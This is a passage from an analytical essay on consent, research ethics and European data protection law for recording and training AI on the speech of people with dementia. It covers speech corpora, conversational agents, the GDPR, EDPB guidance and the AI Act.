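| Direct benefit, or knowledge about the condition at very low risk | Meets it if few people hear the recordings and no quotation identifies anyone | Fails: no direct benefit, no knowledge about dementia, and some risk that the model repeats private words |
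| Someone speaks for each person | Can meet it, with 120 consultees | Could collect the opinions, but they would not repair the other failures |
| Dissent counts | Can meet it by telling people, watching their reactions and removing calls on request | Can meet it only before training; afterwards nobody can take the calls out of the model |

The university must still explain why the 80 people who can consent are not enough. A good reason would be that people in later dementia become distressed for different reasons and respond to different words, so results from the milder group would mislead staff who look after people in later dementia. Wanting a bigger sample is a poor reason.

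In the United States, the university could request a waiver of consent, but the request should fail if the university wants recordings that identify people. All 200 people answer the phone regularly, so asking them or their representatives is tedious but practicable. If the provider removed the identifying details first, the team might not need consent from anyone, and the 120 people would lose the protection of a representative.

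The company's proposal does badly on nearly every condition, but it may not have to meet them, because no ethics committee will review it if it counts as product improvement rather than research. Research regulators could therefore scrutinize it less than the proposal meant to help people with cognitive impairment, even though it has a weaker case for using their words. Data protection and consumer law may still prevent it from going ahead.

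Research rules exist because researchers expose some people to risk for the benefit of others, and a company that trains a general model does the same. Companies could fairly object that they routinely use customer data to fix products, and that requiring a committee meeting for every software fault would leave Joan with a broken phone. A provider could keep repairs to Joan's own service outside the research conditions and voluntarily apply those conditions to any use that mainly serves other people. Under that policy, it would turn down the chatbot company.

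A narrower model might be easier to justify. A developer who wants to improve speech recognition for people with dementia cannot substitute recordings of healthy speakers, so the project would concern the condition and need this group. It would still have to keep the risk very low and find a way to respect objections made after training.

### Leaving people out by reflex

Researchers and committees can also make the opposite mistake and exclude everyone with a cognitive impairment because it seems safer. The English rules also make exclusion easier. According to the HRA, a team that plans to withdraw anyone who loses capacity needs no approval under the Mental Capacity Act, though it may need ordinary ethical approval. A team that wants to keep these participants must apply to a recognised committee and find a consultee for each one. A doctoral student with a year of funding may see exclusion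 as the only way to finish.

In *Journey of ethics*, Thoft, Ward and Youell (2020) cite earlier work suggesting that worry about satisfying ethics committees may keep researchers from involving people with dementia. They also warn that several layers of protection can give people less chance to speak for themselves. The refusals they met in their own research came from dementia organisations rather than ethics committees. One branch of a dementia charity turned Youell's study away, though another welcomed it. A dementia service told Ward that she could not speak directly to its members and that staff couldn't think of anyone who would want to take part.

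This is evidence of reflexive exclusion, but mostly by the organisations that control access to people with dementia. The evidence against ethics committees is indirect, and nobody seems to have counted how often they exclude people without good reason. Committees may do more damage by discouraging researchers from proposing studies than by rejecting proposals.

At the meeting that Diaz and colleagues describe, people with dementia said that misconceptions about their abilities can keep them out of research, partly because the public associates dementia with its late stages. They weren't asking for an end to ethical review, and some may find it reassuring that a study needs approval.

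Exclusion also distorts what researchers learn. The study in which adult children misjudged their mothers' views of cameras had left out women with signs of cognitive decline, so it could not show what those women wanted. By contrast, Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies*, interviewed eight residents of American long-term care facilities about living with fall monitors, four of whom had dementia. With a review board's approval, they sought consent from a proxy where necessary, timed interviews for when people were alert, and paused and rescheduled if someone showed distress.

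Carol, one of the residents with dementia, answered a question about the monitors with a long story about catching her foot in her walker one Christmas and shouting for help. It took patience to see that she was explaining why she felt safer with the monitors. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, and a rule excluding people with dementia would have kept her from being asked at all.

The World Medical Association now requires researchers to weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion when a vulnerable group has distinctive health needs. A committee can apply this by asking researchers to justify every exclusion, as it already does for every risk. The criterion "Participants must not have a diagnosis of dementia" may be reasonable in a study of general chatbot users. In a study of Joan's companion, it would exclude many of the people who depend on the product, including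 some who could have consented for themselves.

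## How dementia conversation studies and speech collections obtained consent

Some recordings of people with dementia that are now used to train software were made decades ago. In the 1980s, a team at the University of Pittsburgh asked people with dementia and healthy volunteers to describe a drawing of a boy stealing biscuits while his mother lets the sink overflow. These recordings are part of the Pitt Corpus, which is held in DementiaBank, the dementia section of an online archive of spoken language called TalkBank. TalkBank's index also lists verbal fluency, sentence-making and story recall tasks in the corpus.

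In the 2020 ADReSS (Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech) contest, teams used picture descriptions selected from the corpus to try to build software that could identify which speakers had Alzheimer's disease. TalkBank's *DementiaBank* page lists it with several later contests, including a 2021 version called ADReSSo.

### Old consent and new uses

A volunteer recorded in 1985 could have understood that researchers would study how dementia affects speech, and perhaps that they would share her tape with colleagues. Whatever her form said, she did not specifically consent to strangers downloading the tape to train a neural network, because nobody could have told her then that this would happen.

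Broad consent is a better argument for using the tapes. If a woman agreed to research on language in dementia, software that detects dementia from speech falls roughly within that area. Researchers in 1985 could already fit an equation to pause counts, and training a classifier is a much more powerful version of the same work. But a large model can sometimes repeat her words, which an equation with five coefficients cannot do. An insurer could also use a dementia detector to screen callers who never asked for it, and if she volunteered to help doctors, she might not have wanted that. Her consent to dementia research gives some support for training a detector, but none for training a general chatbot.

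Researchers can no longer ask most of the speakers for consent, because nearly everyone who had dementia in the mid-1980s has died. The Common Rule does not cover the speakers who have died, since it protects only living people. Google has a similar problem with Project Euphonia, its large collection of disordered speech. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google cannot distribute those recordings because the original consent did not cover distribution.

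The conditions of access are now the main protection for the Pitt speakers. Under TalkBank's *Ground Rules*, only faculty researchers and clinicians can get a password for DementiaBank. Students must get access through a supervisor, who takes responsibility for what they do with the data. Nobody may post the recordings elsewhere or build them into commercial products such as large language models. Researchers may upload recordings to an online AI service only if they have chosen the option that stops the service from keeping them.

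These rules are much better than an open download, but they have gaps. Registered companies may use the data to develop algorithms as long as the data do not go into a model. That distinction is hard to apply because developing a neural network on recordings normally means adjusting its parameters to fit them. The upload rule works only if every researcher finds the right setting in time. The conditions can also change after the speakers have died, and DementiaBank's page carries a notice that the repository is under review "in compliance with Administration directives".

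Newer collections ask about sharing from the start. TalkBank tells contributors to name it in their consent forms. DementiaBank's current recruitment page, *Unlocking Clues to Cognitive Decline Through Storytelling*, tells volunteers that their stories will go into a password-protected database and help researchers learn how language and thinking change with age. This explains the storage clearly, but volunteers would be unlikely to expect their recordings to be used in a contest to diagnose people by voice. All participants in *PROCESS-2* (2026), a set of recordings for detecting early cognitive impairment, consented to controlled sharing for research. Applicants for the data must state their affiliation and purpose, and the data use agreement forbids commercial use, redistribution and attempts to identify anyone.

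### Recording speech for companies

The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois asks people directly whether companies may use their voices to improve speech recognition, which makes far more errors on impaired speech. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft pay for the project. It first recruited adults with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the nerves that control movement), cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, and adults who had had a stroke. Down syndrome usually involves an intellectual disability, and a stroke can damage language or judgement. Nearly 2,000 people had enrolled by August 2025 (Speech Accessibility Project, 2025).

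Participants mostly read sentences aloud, such as commands to a digital assistant. They also answer questions like "How would you spend a rainy day?" They don't have to reveal secrets to take part. If Joan's provider needs examples of how she speaks, it could ask her to read a shopping list aloud instead of using her private calls.

Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues explain that participants consent on an online form, and that a mentor makes sure they understand it before approving them. For the Parkinson's group, the mentors were speech-language pathologists. The form states that the data will go to both commercial and non-commercial users, who must protect the recordings from theft and not try to identify anyone. Mentors also screen cognitive function, but only to check whether someone can manage the recording process, which is a different ability from understanding who will receive the data.

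By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's disease had registered for a meeting with a mentor. Mentors approved 283 and turned away the other 463 because their speech sounded normal. The paper therefore reports nobody who failed the check that they understood the consent form, which needs some explanation. The mentors may have explained the form very well, or people with serious cognitive trouble may not have signed up.

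The project adapted its recruitment for other groups. Graduate students walk people with Down syndrome and their caregivers through signing up (Speech Accessibility Project, 2023), and mentors help people who have had a stroke to "understand and consent" (Speech Accessibility Project, 2024). Stroke participants must be able to answer yes/no questions and follow basic instructions, according to *Share Your Voice with the Speech Accessibility Project*, a recruitment page from Lingraphica, the company that found them. This rule is fair for people with aphasia, who may understand much more than they can say, but a "yes" to "Do you understand?" is weak evidence that they do. A mentor could ask them to point to a picture of who will get the recordings, or ask a question and its opposite to see whether they answer "yes" to both.

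Some adults with Down syndrome have a court-appointed guardian, but neither the 2024 paper nor the project's FAQ mentions guardians. Even if a guardian signs, the participant should have to agree too, because she will spend hours reading sentences into a microphone. A project that recruits this group should publish what it does when a participant and her guardian disagree.

### Helpers, payment and pressure

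A spouse, roommate or adult child can learn to help with the recording. Under the plan in the registry entry reproduced in TrialX's *Speech Accessibility Project*, caregivers would read the prompts to anyone who could not read them, and those caregivers would have to agree to being recorded too. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues describe a synthetic voice reading the prompts instead. That seems better because the participant needs less help and the project records one fewer person.

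The Speech Accessibility Project pays participants up to $180 and caregivers up to $90 in Amazon gift codes, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Each receives a third of the money after the participant's 200th, 400th and 600th samples. The work takes three to seven hours, so the total is reasonable. Paying at milestones is a worse idea, because if a participant stops after 150 samples, neither she nor her caregiver gets anything. A daughter who sees her mother tiring at sample 580 also has a small financial reason to coax her through the last 20. Paying participants and caregivers for each session would avoid these problems.

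Recruiting through familiar organisations creates a similar tension. Potential participants often did not know or trust the Speech Accessibility Project, and some associated research with bad experiences. The project therefore worked with nearly 15 partners that already served the groups it wanted to recruit. In many cases, the partners' employees helped people get started and reminded them to keep recording if they were able. In July 2025 the project announced a partnership with Pathfinder Village, a residential community in New York for people with Down syndrome and other developmental disabilities.

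Two speech-language pathologists at a care centre in Delaware encouraged residents to take part in the Speech Accessibility Project. In an interview with the project, one said that taking part let residents help others and feel "part of something bigger". The other said that many residents rely on voice technology and are frustrated when it fails. Those are good reasons to invite them, and people who trust a therapist may ask her questions they would not ask a stranger. But they may also agree to avoid disappointing her. She could introduce the project, and someone from outside the centre could then ask for consent.

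### Who gets the recordings, and how to leave

The five companies could receive data from June 2023 and other research organisations from April 2024, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2023). Researchers can keep applying for access "in perpetuity". The current package holds 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, and about 65 organisations are using the data, according to the Speech Accessibility Project's *Conduct research through the project*. Each organisation must sign an agreement but may use the data for commercial development. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues argue that a ban on commercial use, like TalkBank's, would defeat the purpose, because companies make the products that people with disabilities need to use. The argument is sound for a collection whose speakers knew about commercial use when they agreed, but it doesn't justify opening the Pitt tapes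 to companies.

If a participant withdraws, the Speech Accessibility Project emails everyone who uses its data and tells them to remove her recordings, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. The consent form promises to keep her recordings out of future experiments, but not to remove them from models that companies have already trained.

*CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection that combines 61 sets of speech recordings. More than half of its speakers with dysarthria (slurred or weak speech caused by nerve or brain damage) come from the Speech Accessibility Project. Under the project's agreement with data users, a trained model counts as "Results" rather than "Data" if it contains no more than a trivial portion of the recordings. A company may sell such a model and keep it after the agreement ends, even if a speaker has withdrawn in the meantime.

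The consent form for HeardAI, another American speech collection, is blunter. It says that people cannot withdraw after submitting their samples, because the samples would be hard to separate from the datasets and models. This gives participants less control, but it is easier to understand than a right to withdraw whose limits they have to work out themselves.

Consent terms can also get lost as recordings move between collections. Muller and colleagues hold individual consent records for only a few of their 61 sources. They mostly rely on each custodian's ethics approval, which they admit does not automatically cover combining the data. One source, a set of recordings in the Ghanaian language Akan, has an open licence that omits a restriction in the consent form, which allows the recordings to be used only for training speech recognition.

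### AI that calls and interviews people

People who record sentences for a speech collection know that researchers want their voices, but the recording may seem incidental to someone talking with an AI. The UK Dementia Research Institute is testing an automated service that phones people with dementia whose smart homes it monitors. The study began recruiting in late August 2026 and will collect data for at least six months. *Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care Pathways* (Serban and Vaidyanathan, 2026) gives two aims for the calls: to handle simple queries and save staff time, and to provide speech that the team will analyse for signs of cognitive decline.

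A man who answers a call about a faulty sensor could therefore also be supplying evidence about his memory. He may want the help but not the analysis, so the team should ask for his consent to each separately. It should also decide in advance whether to tell him if his speech suggests that he is getting worse. His wife may answer the phone, and she needs a say in how her voice is used. The team plans to add features during the study and should ask for consent again if any of them uses the calls differently. The protocol's abstract does not say how the team obtains consent, what it does when someone lacks capacity, or whether the calls use an outside company's model.

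In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent that interviewed 30 adults with suspected dementia before their clinic visits at Emory University in Atlanta. Each patient came with somebody who knew them well, often a spouse or child, and the agent questioned the two together, as a specialist normally would. The topics included changes in personality, so a patient might hear her husband describe her in ways he never had before. Before agreeing, both people need to know that this could happen and that they will be recorded talking about the patient.

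A researcher sat at the side of the room throughout and could have noticed distress that software would miss. The agent's instructions were to steer people back to a question once if they went off topic, and then move on. This suits people who may change the subject because they have lost track of the conversation or because they don't want to answer.

Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested a voice agent called ARC with 80 older adults over three days, before trying it with a more vulnerable group. This order is cautious if the later study happens, but the results so far cannot show what people with cognitive impairment would accept. Participants were generally more comfortable with ARC using their data to personalise its support than with clinicians or care partners receiving it. A consent form that focuses on the technology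 company and only briefly mentions the family may therefore neglect what worries people most.

Both American trials sent conversations through commercial systems. Emory used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 through Amazon's cloud service and stored the audio and transcripts. ARC used OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, discarded the audio and kept transcripts and summaries. Breithaupt and colleagues say Amazon's service meets their institution's security requirements. A supplier can keep recordings secure and still use them for training if its contract allows, so a team should also tell participants how long each supplier keeps their conversations and whether it may train on them. UK teams that borrow Amical's phones face the same issue, and Dementia Researcher advises them to involve their data protection officer early because the company's AI processes the conversations.

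| Project | Who speaks | What consent has to cover | Who uses or processes the speech | What withdrawal could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt Corpus and ADReSS | People with dementia and healthy volunteers, 1980s | Dementia research; nobody could then explain today's model training | Approved researchers and clinicians; no commercial products | Very little, since most of the people with dementia have died |
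| PROCESS-2 | People tested for early cognitive impairment | Controlled sharing for research | Approved researchers; no commercial use | Future access |
| Speech Accessibility Project | Adults with speech disabilities, sometimes with a caregiver | Commercial and non-commercial use, including training | Five sponsors and other organisations that sign the agreement | Future experiments, but not models already trained |
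| UK Dementia Research Institute calls | People with dementia and others in the household | Practical calls and speech analysis, as separate choices | The research team; the abstract names no model supplier | Future calls and analysis, but not methods already developed |
| Emory interviews | Patients and the people who accompany them | A joint recorded interview about the patient | The research team, through Amazon's cloud | Stored audio and transcripts |
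| ARC | Older adults in general | Personal conversations, and the summaries made from them | The research team, through Microsoft's cloud | Transcripts and summaries; no audio remains |

Joan's provider could combine the better practices of these projects, though none is a complete model. It could ask about commercial training as openly as the Speech Accessibility Project does and have a person check her understanding. It could discard audio it does not need, as ARC does, and put a researcher in the room for early trials, as Emory did. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets* (2024) also recommends telling people what others might infer from their speech, which consent forms easily miss. Joan may happily share a description of a kitchen without realising that it could reveal her diagnosis.

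Researchers could also publish much more about consent with little extra work. The Speech Accessibility Project's 2024 paper does not report how its mentors tested understanding, how often they had to explain the form again, or how many people later withdrew. A paragraph with those details, and the number of participants for whom someone else signed, would let an ethics committee judge whether a consent process had worked.

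## European data protection law: finding a lawful basis

In Europe, anyone who records Joan's calls needs a lawful basis for processing them, even if someone has carefully asked her to take part. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places this duty on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Joan's phone company is a controller, and a university becomes one when it receives her recordings for its own study. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so Joan has much the same protection in England, though EU guidelines and reforms do not bind British regulators.

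Under Article 6, a controller needs one of six legal bases for every use of personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or legitimate interests that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. For special-category data, which include health data, the controller must also satisfy Article 9. It forbids the use of such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, vital interests, health and social care, or scientific research under a suitable law.

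Contracts and legitimate interests are legal bases under Article 6, but Article 9 has no general exception for either. A company that wants to improve its product might therefore be able to lawfully use Joan's opinions about the weather but not what she says about her hip.

### When a conversation counts as health data

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. "I fell on Sunday and my hip hurts" clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a call qualifies if Joan mistakes the voice on the phone for Margaret from next door. She says nothing about her health, but anyone who read the transcripts of three such calls would suspect dementia.

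The Court of Justice of the European Union has twice held that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data from which sensitive information can be inferred. The first case, C-184/20 (2022), concerned a Lithuanian rule that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court applied Article 9 because readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from the partner's name. The second, C-21/23 (2024), concerned a pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that customers' order details were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription. This applied even if a customer might have been buying for somebody else, or if the conclusion about anyone's health was only probable.

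The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, cites both cases in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The draft treats data as special-category if someone could deduce sensitive information from the data.

The pharmacy case is similar to Joan's. Alison ordered a product for her mother, and if the company markets it for people with dementia, the delivery address is a clue to Joan's diagnosis. The customer list may therefore be health data even before Joan's first call.

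Lawyers disagree more about whether Article 9 covers passing mentions of health. In a 2023 Meta case (C-252/21), the Court said that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Most people mention their health sooner or later, so a strict reading would extend Article 9 to nearly every chatbot's records. The argument for a narrower reading is mainly practical. Few companies could comply if a remark about a headache triggered the same rules as a medical file. On this view, it might make more sense to ask whether the company was trying to learn about anyone's health.

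A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reform would have narrowed the law's definition of special-category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive characteristic. The Commission dropped that change before publication, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

This dispute matters a lot for general chatbots but much less for Joan's phone. A company that sells a companion to people with dementia knows from the start that users will talk about their health, so it can hardly call those remarks incidental.

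### The EDPB on people who cannot consent

The EDPB adopted its research guidelines on 15 April 2026 as a draft for public consultation. The consultation closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December, so the wording may still change. The guidelines cover only research, but they address incapacity more directly than the GDPR does.

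Paragraph 37 concerns medical research with patients. If a mental or physical condition severely affects a patient's capacity to consent, the controller "should refrain from relying on consent". Being a patient does not by itself prevent someone from consenting freely. The word "severely" excludes many people with mild to moderate dementia from this advice. It makes sense to assess each use of data separately, as with any other test of capacity.

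According to footnote 54 of the guidelines, national law may allow spouses, family members or legal guardians to consent to data processing in medical research when the participant is incapacitated. The guidelines do not create that power themselves, so Alison's signature would count only in a country whose law gives it to relatives. Even there, the power to consent to medical research does not extend to letting a company train a product.

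Example 7 describes a private institute that wants to study how public bodies treat people with a neurological disease. No law authorises the institute to use their health data, so it needs explicit consent. It asks a patients' organisation, which advises that most people with the disease can consent but some are too ill to do so. The institute goes ahead but excludes anyone it decides cannot consent freely.

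The institute is right to ask patients' representatives, but the result is troubling because people with the most severe disease may well have the worst experiences with public offices, and the study will not cover them. The institute excludes them because it lacks another legal basis, not because including them would be unethical. A national research law with proper safeguards would serve these patients better. The example also does not make clear how the institute decides who is too ill.

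#### Broad and dynamic consent

The EDPB accepts both broad and dynamic consent. A controller that uses broad consent has to describe the area of research more specifically than "scientific research", for example as "medical research in the field of oncology". It should also compensate for the remaining vagueness, for example by publishing details of each new project, setting up an oversight body that includes a participants' representative, or limiting how long the consent lasts.

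In one of the EDPB's examples, hospitals may add a patient's new treatment data to a research database for five years, after which they must ask for consent again. Five years is reasonable for most patients, but Joan could lose capacity in the second year. The EDPB recommends dynamic consent where researchers meet participants regularly over a long period, and warns that tools for managing consent should not create a digital divide.

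#### Taking part and processing data

A person's agreement to take part in research is separate from her consent to the processing of her data. Agreement to take part protects her dignity and her bodily and mental integrity, and research ethics or other laws may require it. Consent to data processing is one of several legal bases under the GDPR. Joan might agree to let an interviewer visit her while the university relies on research law, rather than her consent, to process the recording. A consultee's advice under the Mental Capacity Act can help researchers decide whether to include her, but it is not GDPR consent.

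If researchers want both kinds of consent, they can use one form as long as the requests are clearly distinguishable. Complex or sensitive uses may need separate forms. The EDPB also says that a controller cannot make a service depend on consent to research unless the research is necessary for the service and closely connected with it. For example, Joan's company could not require her to join a university study to keep her phone.

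### The six uses once Joan has lost capacity

In month 19 of the imagined schedule, Joan can no longer decide about any current use of her data. Her calls continue because they are good for her. That justification comes from capacity law, and the company must also comply with the GDPR.

Legitimate interests are a better legal basis than a contract for answering Joan's calls. Under Article 6, the contract basis requires a contract with the person whose data the company uses, and the customer is Alison, not Joan. The company can easily show that Joan's interests do not outweigh its own, because it is providing a conversation she enjoys.

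An exception for health data is harder to find. The health and social care exception may apply if a care service provides the phone as part of Joan's care and a professional bound by secrecy is responsible for the data. It is much less likely to cover a phone that her daughter bought online.

Joan's own explicit consent from the first month may be the best alternative. The GDPR does not state whether consent lapses when someone loses capacity. There is a fair argument that it continues for the exact use she agreed to, since she understood that use and never withdrew. But the GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. In practice, Joan can withdraw only if the company acts on signs of reluctance and on requests from Pat, the friend she chose to help her. If it does, her old consent is a reasonable basis for calls and memory notes, but not for anything the company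 has added since.

If a person first receives the phone in later dementia, the company has no earlier consent to rely on. It would then need a representative with authority under national law, or an arrangement with a care service. Without either, even a harmless chat about a sore knee may lack a clear exception under Article 9, which is a flaw in the law.

| Use | Legal basis under Article 6 | Exception under Article 9 | What the company can do |
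|---|---|---|---|
| Answering her | Legitimate interests | Earlier explicit consent, an authorised representative's consent, or care | Continue while she is content |
| Memory notes | Legitimate interests | The same | Keep only notes that help her, and review them regularly |
| Safety review | Legitimate interests; vital interests in an emergency | Vital interests in an emergency; safeguarding law in some countries | Respond to serious danger, without routine listening |
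| Sharing with family or staff | Legitimate interests, which her request for secrecy outweighs | An authorised representative's consent; vital interests in an emergency | Leave sharing off except in an emergency |
| Research | Public interest or legitimate interests | National or EU research law, or an authorised representative's consent | Take part only in approved studies |
| Model training | Possibly legitimate interests | None that clearly fits | Leave her calls out |

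The vital interests exception in Article 9 applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It would cover the evening when Joan reports a blow to the head and starts slurring her words. It would not justify employees sampling ordinary calls in case one reveals a problem. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also allows some use of health data to protect an at-risk adult from neglect or harm when the adult cannot consent. A reviewer could rely on it to report a suspicion that somebody is withholding Joan's food, even if she is in no immediate danger.

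For scientific research, unlike the other uses, the EDPB presumes that reusing data is compatible with the purpose for which a controller first collected them. If the phone company passes recordings to a university for a genuine study, neither has to do the usual compatibility test. Both still need a legal basis, and health data still need an exception under Article 9. The research exception in that article applies only where EU or national law provides for it, so the same study may be lawful without explicit consent in one country and not in another. The university must also meet the separate ethical conditions for including people who cannot consent.

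### Three possible routes to model training

Companies cannot rely on vital interests as the lawful basis for training a model. The EDPB notes in the draft guidelines that this basis would suit research only in rare circumstances, and the GDPR reserves it mainly for cases where no other basis is available. Nobody's life depends on whether a company trains its model on Joan's calls. A better model might one day recognise a stroke from a caller's voice, but the same could be said of almost any medical product, and accepting that argument would extend the exception well beyond emergencies.

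The GDPR's provisions on research are more promising. Under the GDPR, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded work. The EDPB proposes six factors for identifying genuine research: a methodical approach, ethical standards, verifiability and transparency, independence, the aim of contributing to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to add to existing knowledge or apply it in new ways. A project that meets all six can be presumed to qualify, but if it doesn't, the people running it have to justify calling it research.

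The EDPB's factsheet *Scientific research* (2026) contrasts research for society's benefit with "purely an internal data analytics exercise". A developer who trains a speech recogniser for people with dementia, tests it properly and publishes the results could make a good case that this is scientific research, but a company that feeds Joan's calls into a general chatbot and keeps the results to itself could not. Even the first developer would need a national or EU law that allows the use of health data without consent.

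Research ethics rules and the GDPR give companies opposite incentives in how they describe model training. Calling it product improvement may avoid review by an ethics committee, while calling it research brings useful exceptions under the GDPR. A regulator should ask a company that claims these exceptions to show its ethics approval.

#### Legitimate interests

Developers most often rely on legitimate interests as the lawful basis for training. In December 2024, the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which sets out how to assess this basis. The controller must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that pursuing it requires the personal data, and weigh it against the effects on the people concerned.

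Improving a voice companion is a legitimate aim, but necessity is harder to show. Even a company that wants its product to recognise the speech of people with dementia could instead ask people who still have capacity or pay volunteers.

The balance depends partly on what users would reasonably expect. Under the opinion, a notice in a privacy policy is not enough to prove that people expected training. Joan thinks she is talking to a computer in the morning and to Margaret in the evening, and neither belief would lead her to expect training. The balance can improve with safeguards such as removing identities, reducing the risk that a model repeats private words, or offering an unconditional right to refuse before training. Safeguards count as mitigation only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires, as the EDPB repeats in the research guidelines.

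The option to opt out does little for somebody who cannot understand it. Under the GDPR, controllers must take particular care in this balance when the person is a child, but the regulation does not mention adults without capacity. They deserve at least as much care, because a child, unlike Joan, will usually become able to object later.

Even if the company won the balancing argument, it would have satisfied only Article 6. It would still need an exception for health data, and Opinion 28/2024 does not analyse those exceptions. The exception for data that a person has manifestly made public does not cover Joan's calls, because she spoke only to a machine in her kitchen.

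If no route works, the company has to leave the calls out before training starts. Under Opinion 28/2024, authorities may respond to unlawful use by fining the company, restricting its use of the data, or ordering it to erase the dataset or, where proportionate, the model. They judge each case separately. Later use of an anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR, but the developer has to show that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant.

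### The Cologne ruling on Meta

On 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia had asked for an urgent injunction. The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, partly because the posts were already public and Meta had told users, let them object, and taken steps to remove direct identifiers.

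The court also considered sensitive data. Users had made information about themselves public, which is an exception to Article 9's prohibition on processing such data. For posts that revealed sensitive information about other people, the court reasoned that Meta was not seeking such information about any individual, and that the prohibition would apply once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data.

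Companies can cite this as evidence that large-scale training on personal data may be lawful without consent. It offers little support for using Joan's calls, because her words were private and she could not have understood an opportunity to object. If Article 9 applied only after a request, people who cannot make one, like Joan, would get the weakest protection. A company that sells phones to people with dementia also has much less reason than a social network to treat health information as a by-product.

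The ruling came in urgent proceedings, after a summary examination, and does not bind courts elsewhere in Europe. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether the Cologne court read Article 9 correctly.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. One change would state in the GDPR that legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for developing and operating AI. Another would create an exception for some special-category data in training sets.

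Member states opposed the first part in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October they agreed a negotiating position that accepts a version of it, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

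Two accounts of the agreed text differ on how much it would change. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the new Article 88bis would in effect presume that AI companies' interests outweigh those of other people, including people whose old chats they hold, and that its safeguards only restate existing duties. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies would still have to balance their interests against those of the people concerned, and that the right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal basis.

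KIberblick's reading seems closer to the law, since the text relies on a provision that already contains the balancing test. But noyb's worry about what companies will do with the text is realistic. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also warns that people could read the Commission's version as presuming that extensive reuse is lawful.

#### The exception for stray health data

The second change could matter more. The Council's exception would cover sensitive data only if they end up in training material incidentally. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that proved technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

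The Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), explicitly excluded from the exception sensitive data that companies collect through prompts while people use an AI system. If the final law keeps that sentence, the exception will not cover what Joan tells her phone. It is unclear whether the October text keeps it. Even without that sentence, the draft limited the exception to data that the company did not initially envisage using and had taken steps to avoid, a condition that a dementia companion would struggle to meet.

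Under the same draft, controllers would be expected to consider whether training benefits users and society, for example by making services more accessible. That would help a developer who wants to improve speech recognition for people with dementia, but only with the balancing test under Article 6.

A less prominent change concerns pseudonymised data, from which a controller has removed direct identifiers while keeping a way to restore them. KIberblick explains that such data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people in it. Joan's provider could then send her pseudonymised transcripts to an outside developer, and the GDPR might not apply to that developer. It would apply if the developer could recognise her from the details about the choir, the post office and the fall. The GDPR would also still cover a company that only processes data on the provider's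 behalf.

None of this is law. Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to agree one in February 2027. By December, divisions within the largest political group had led Parliament to pause its talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv. A provider should plan for the present GDPR and not collect recordings in the hope that a later law will permit training.

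### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It can apply even if the maker did not intend this.

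The ban would clearly cover a companion that used Joan's confusion to persuade her to hand over her savings. It might also cover one that pretended to be Margaret and made Joan too anxious to hang up, if the harm were serious enough. The ban does not require a company to check capacity, obtain consent or keep conversations out of training. A company could misuse Joan's recordings without changing her behaviour, and the GDPR would remain the main protection.

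### Who can exercise Joan's rights

The GDPR gives Joan the right to see and correct her data, ask for it to be erased, and object to some uses of it. An objection doesn't have to take any particular form, so if she tells the phone that she doesn't want strangers listening, the company should treat this as an objection. It needs to build the companion so that her words reach somebody who can act on them.

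In research, a controller may refuse to erase data if erasure would probably make the study impossible or seriously impair it. It may also reject an objection if the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The EDPB wants controllers to interpret both exceptions narrowly and judge each case individually. One person's calls will rarely be essential to a study of 200 people, so researchers should normally be able to grant her request.

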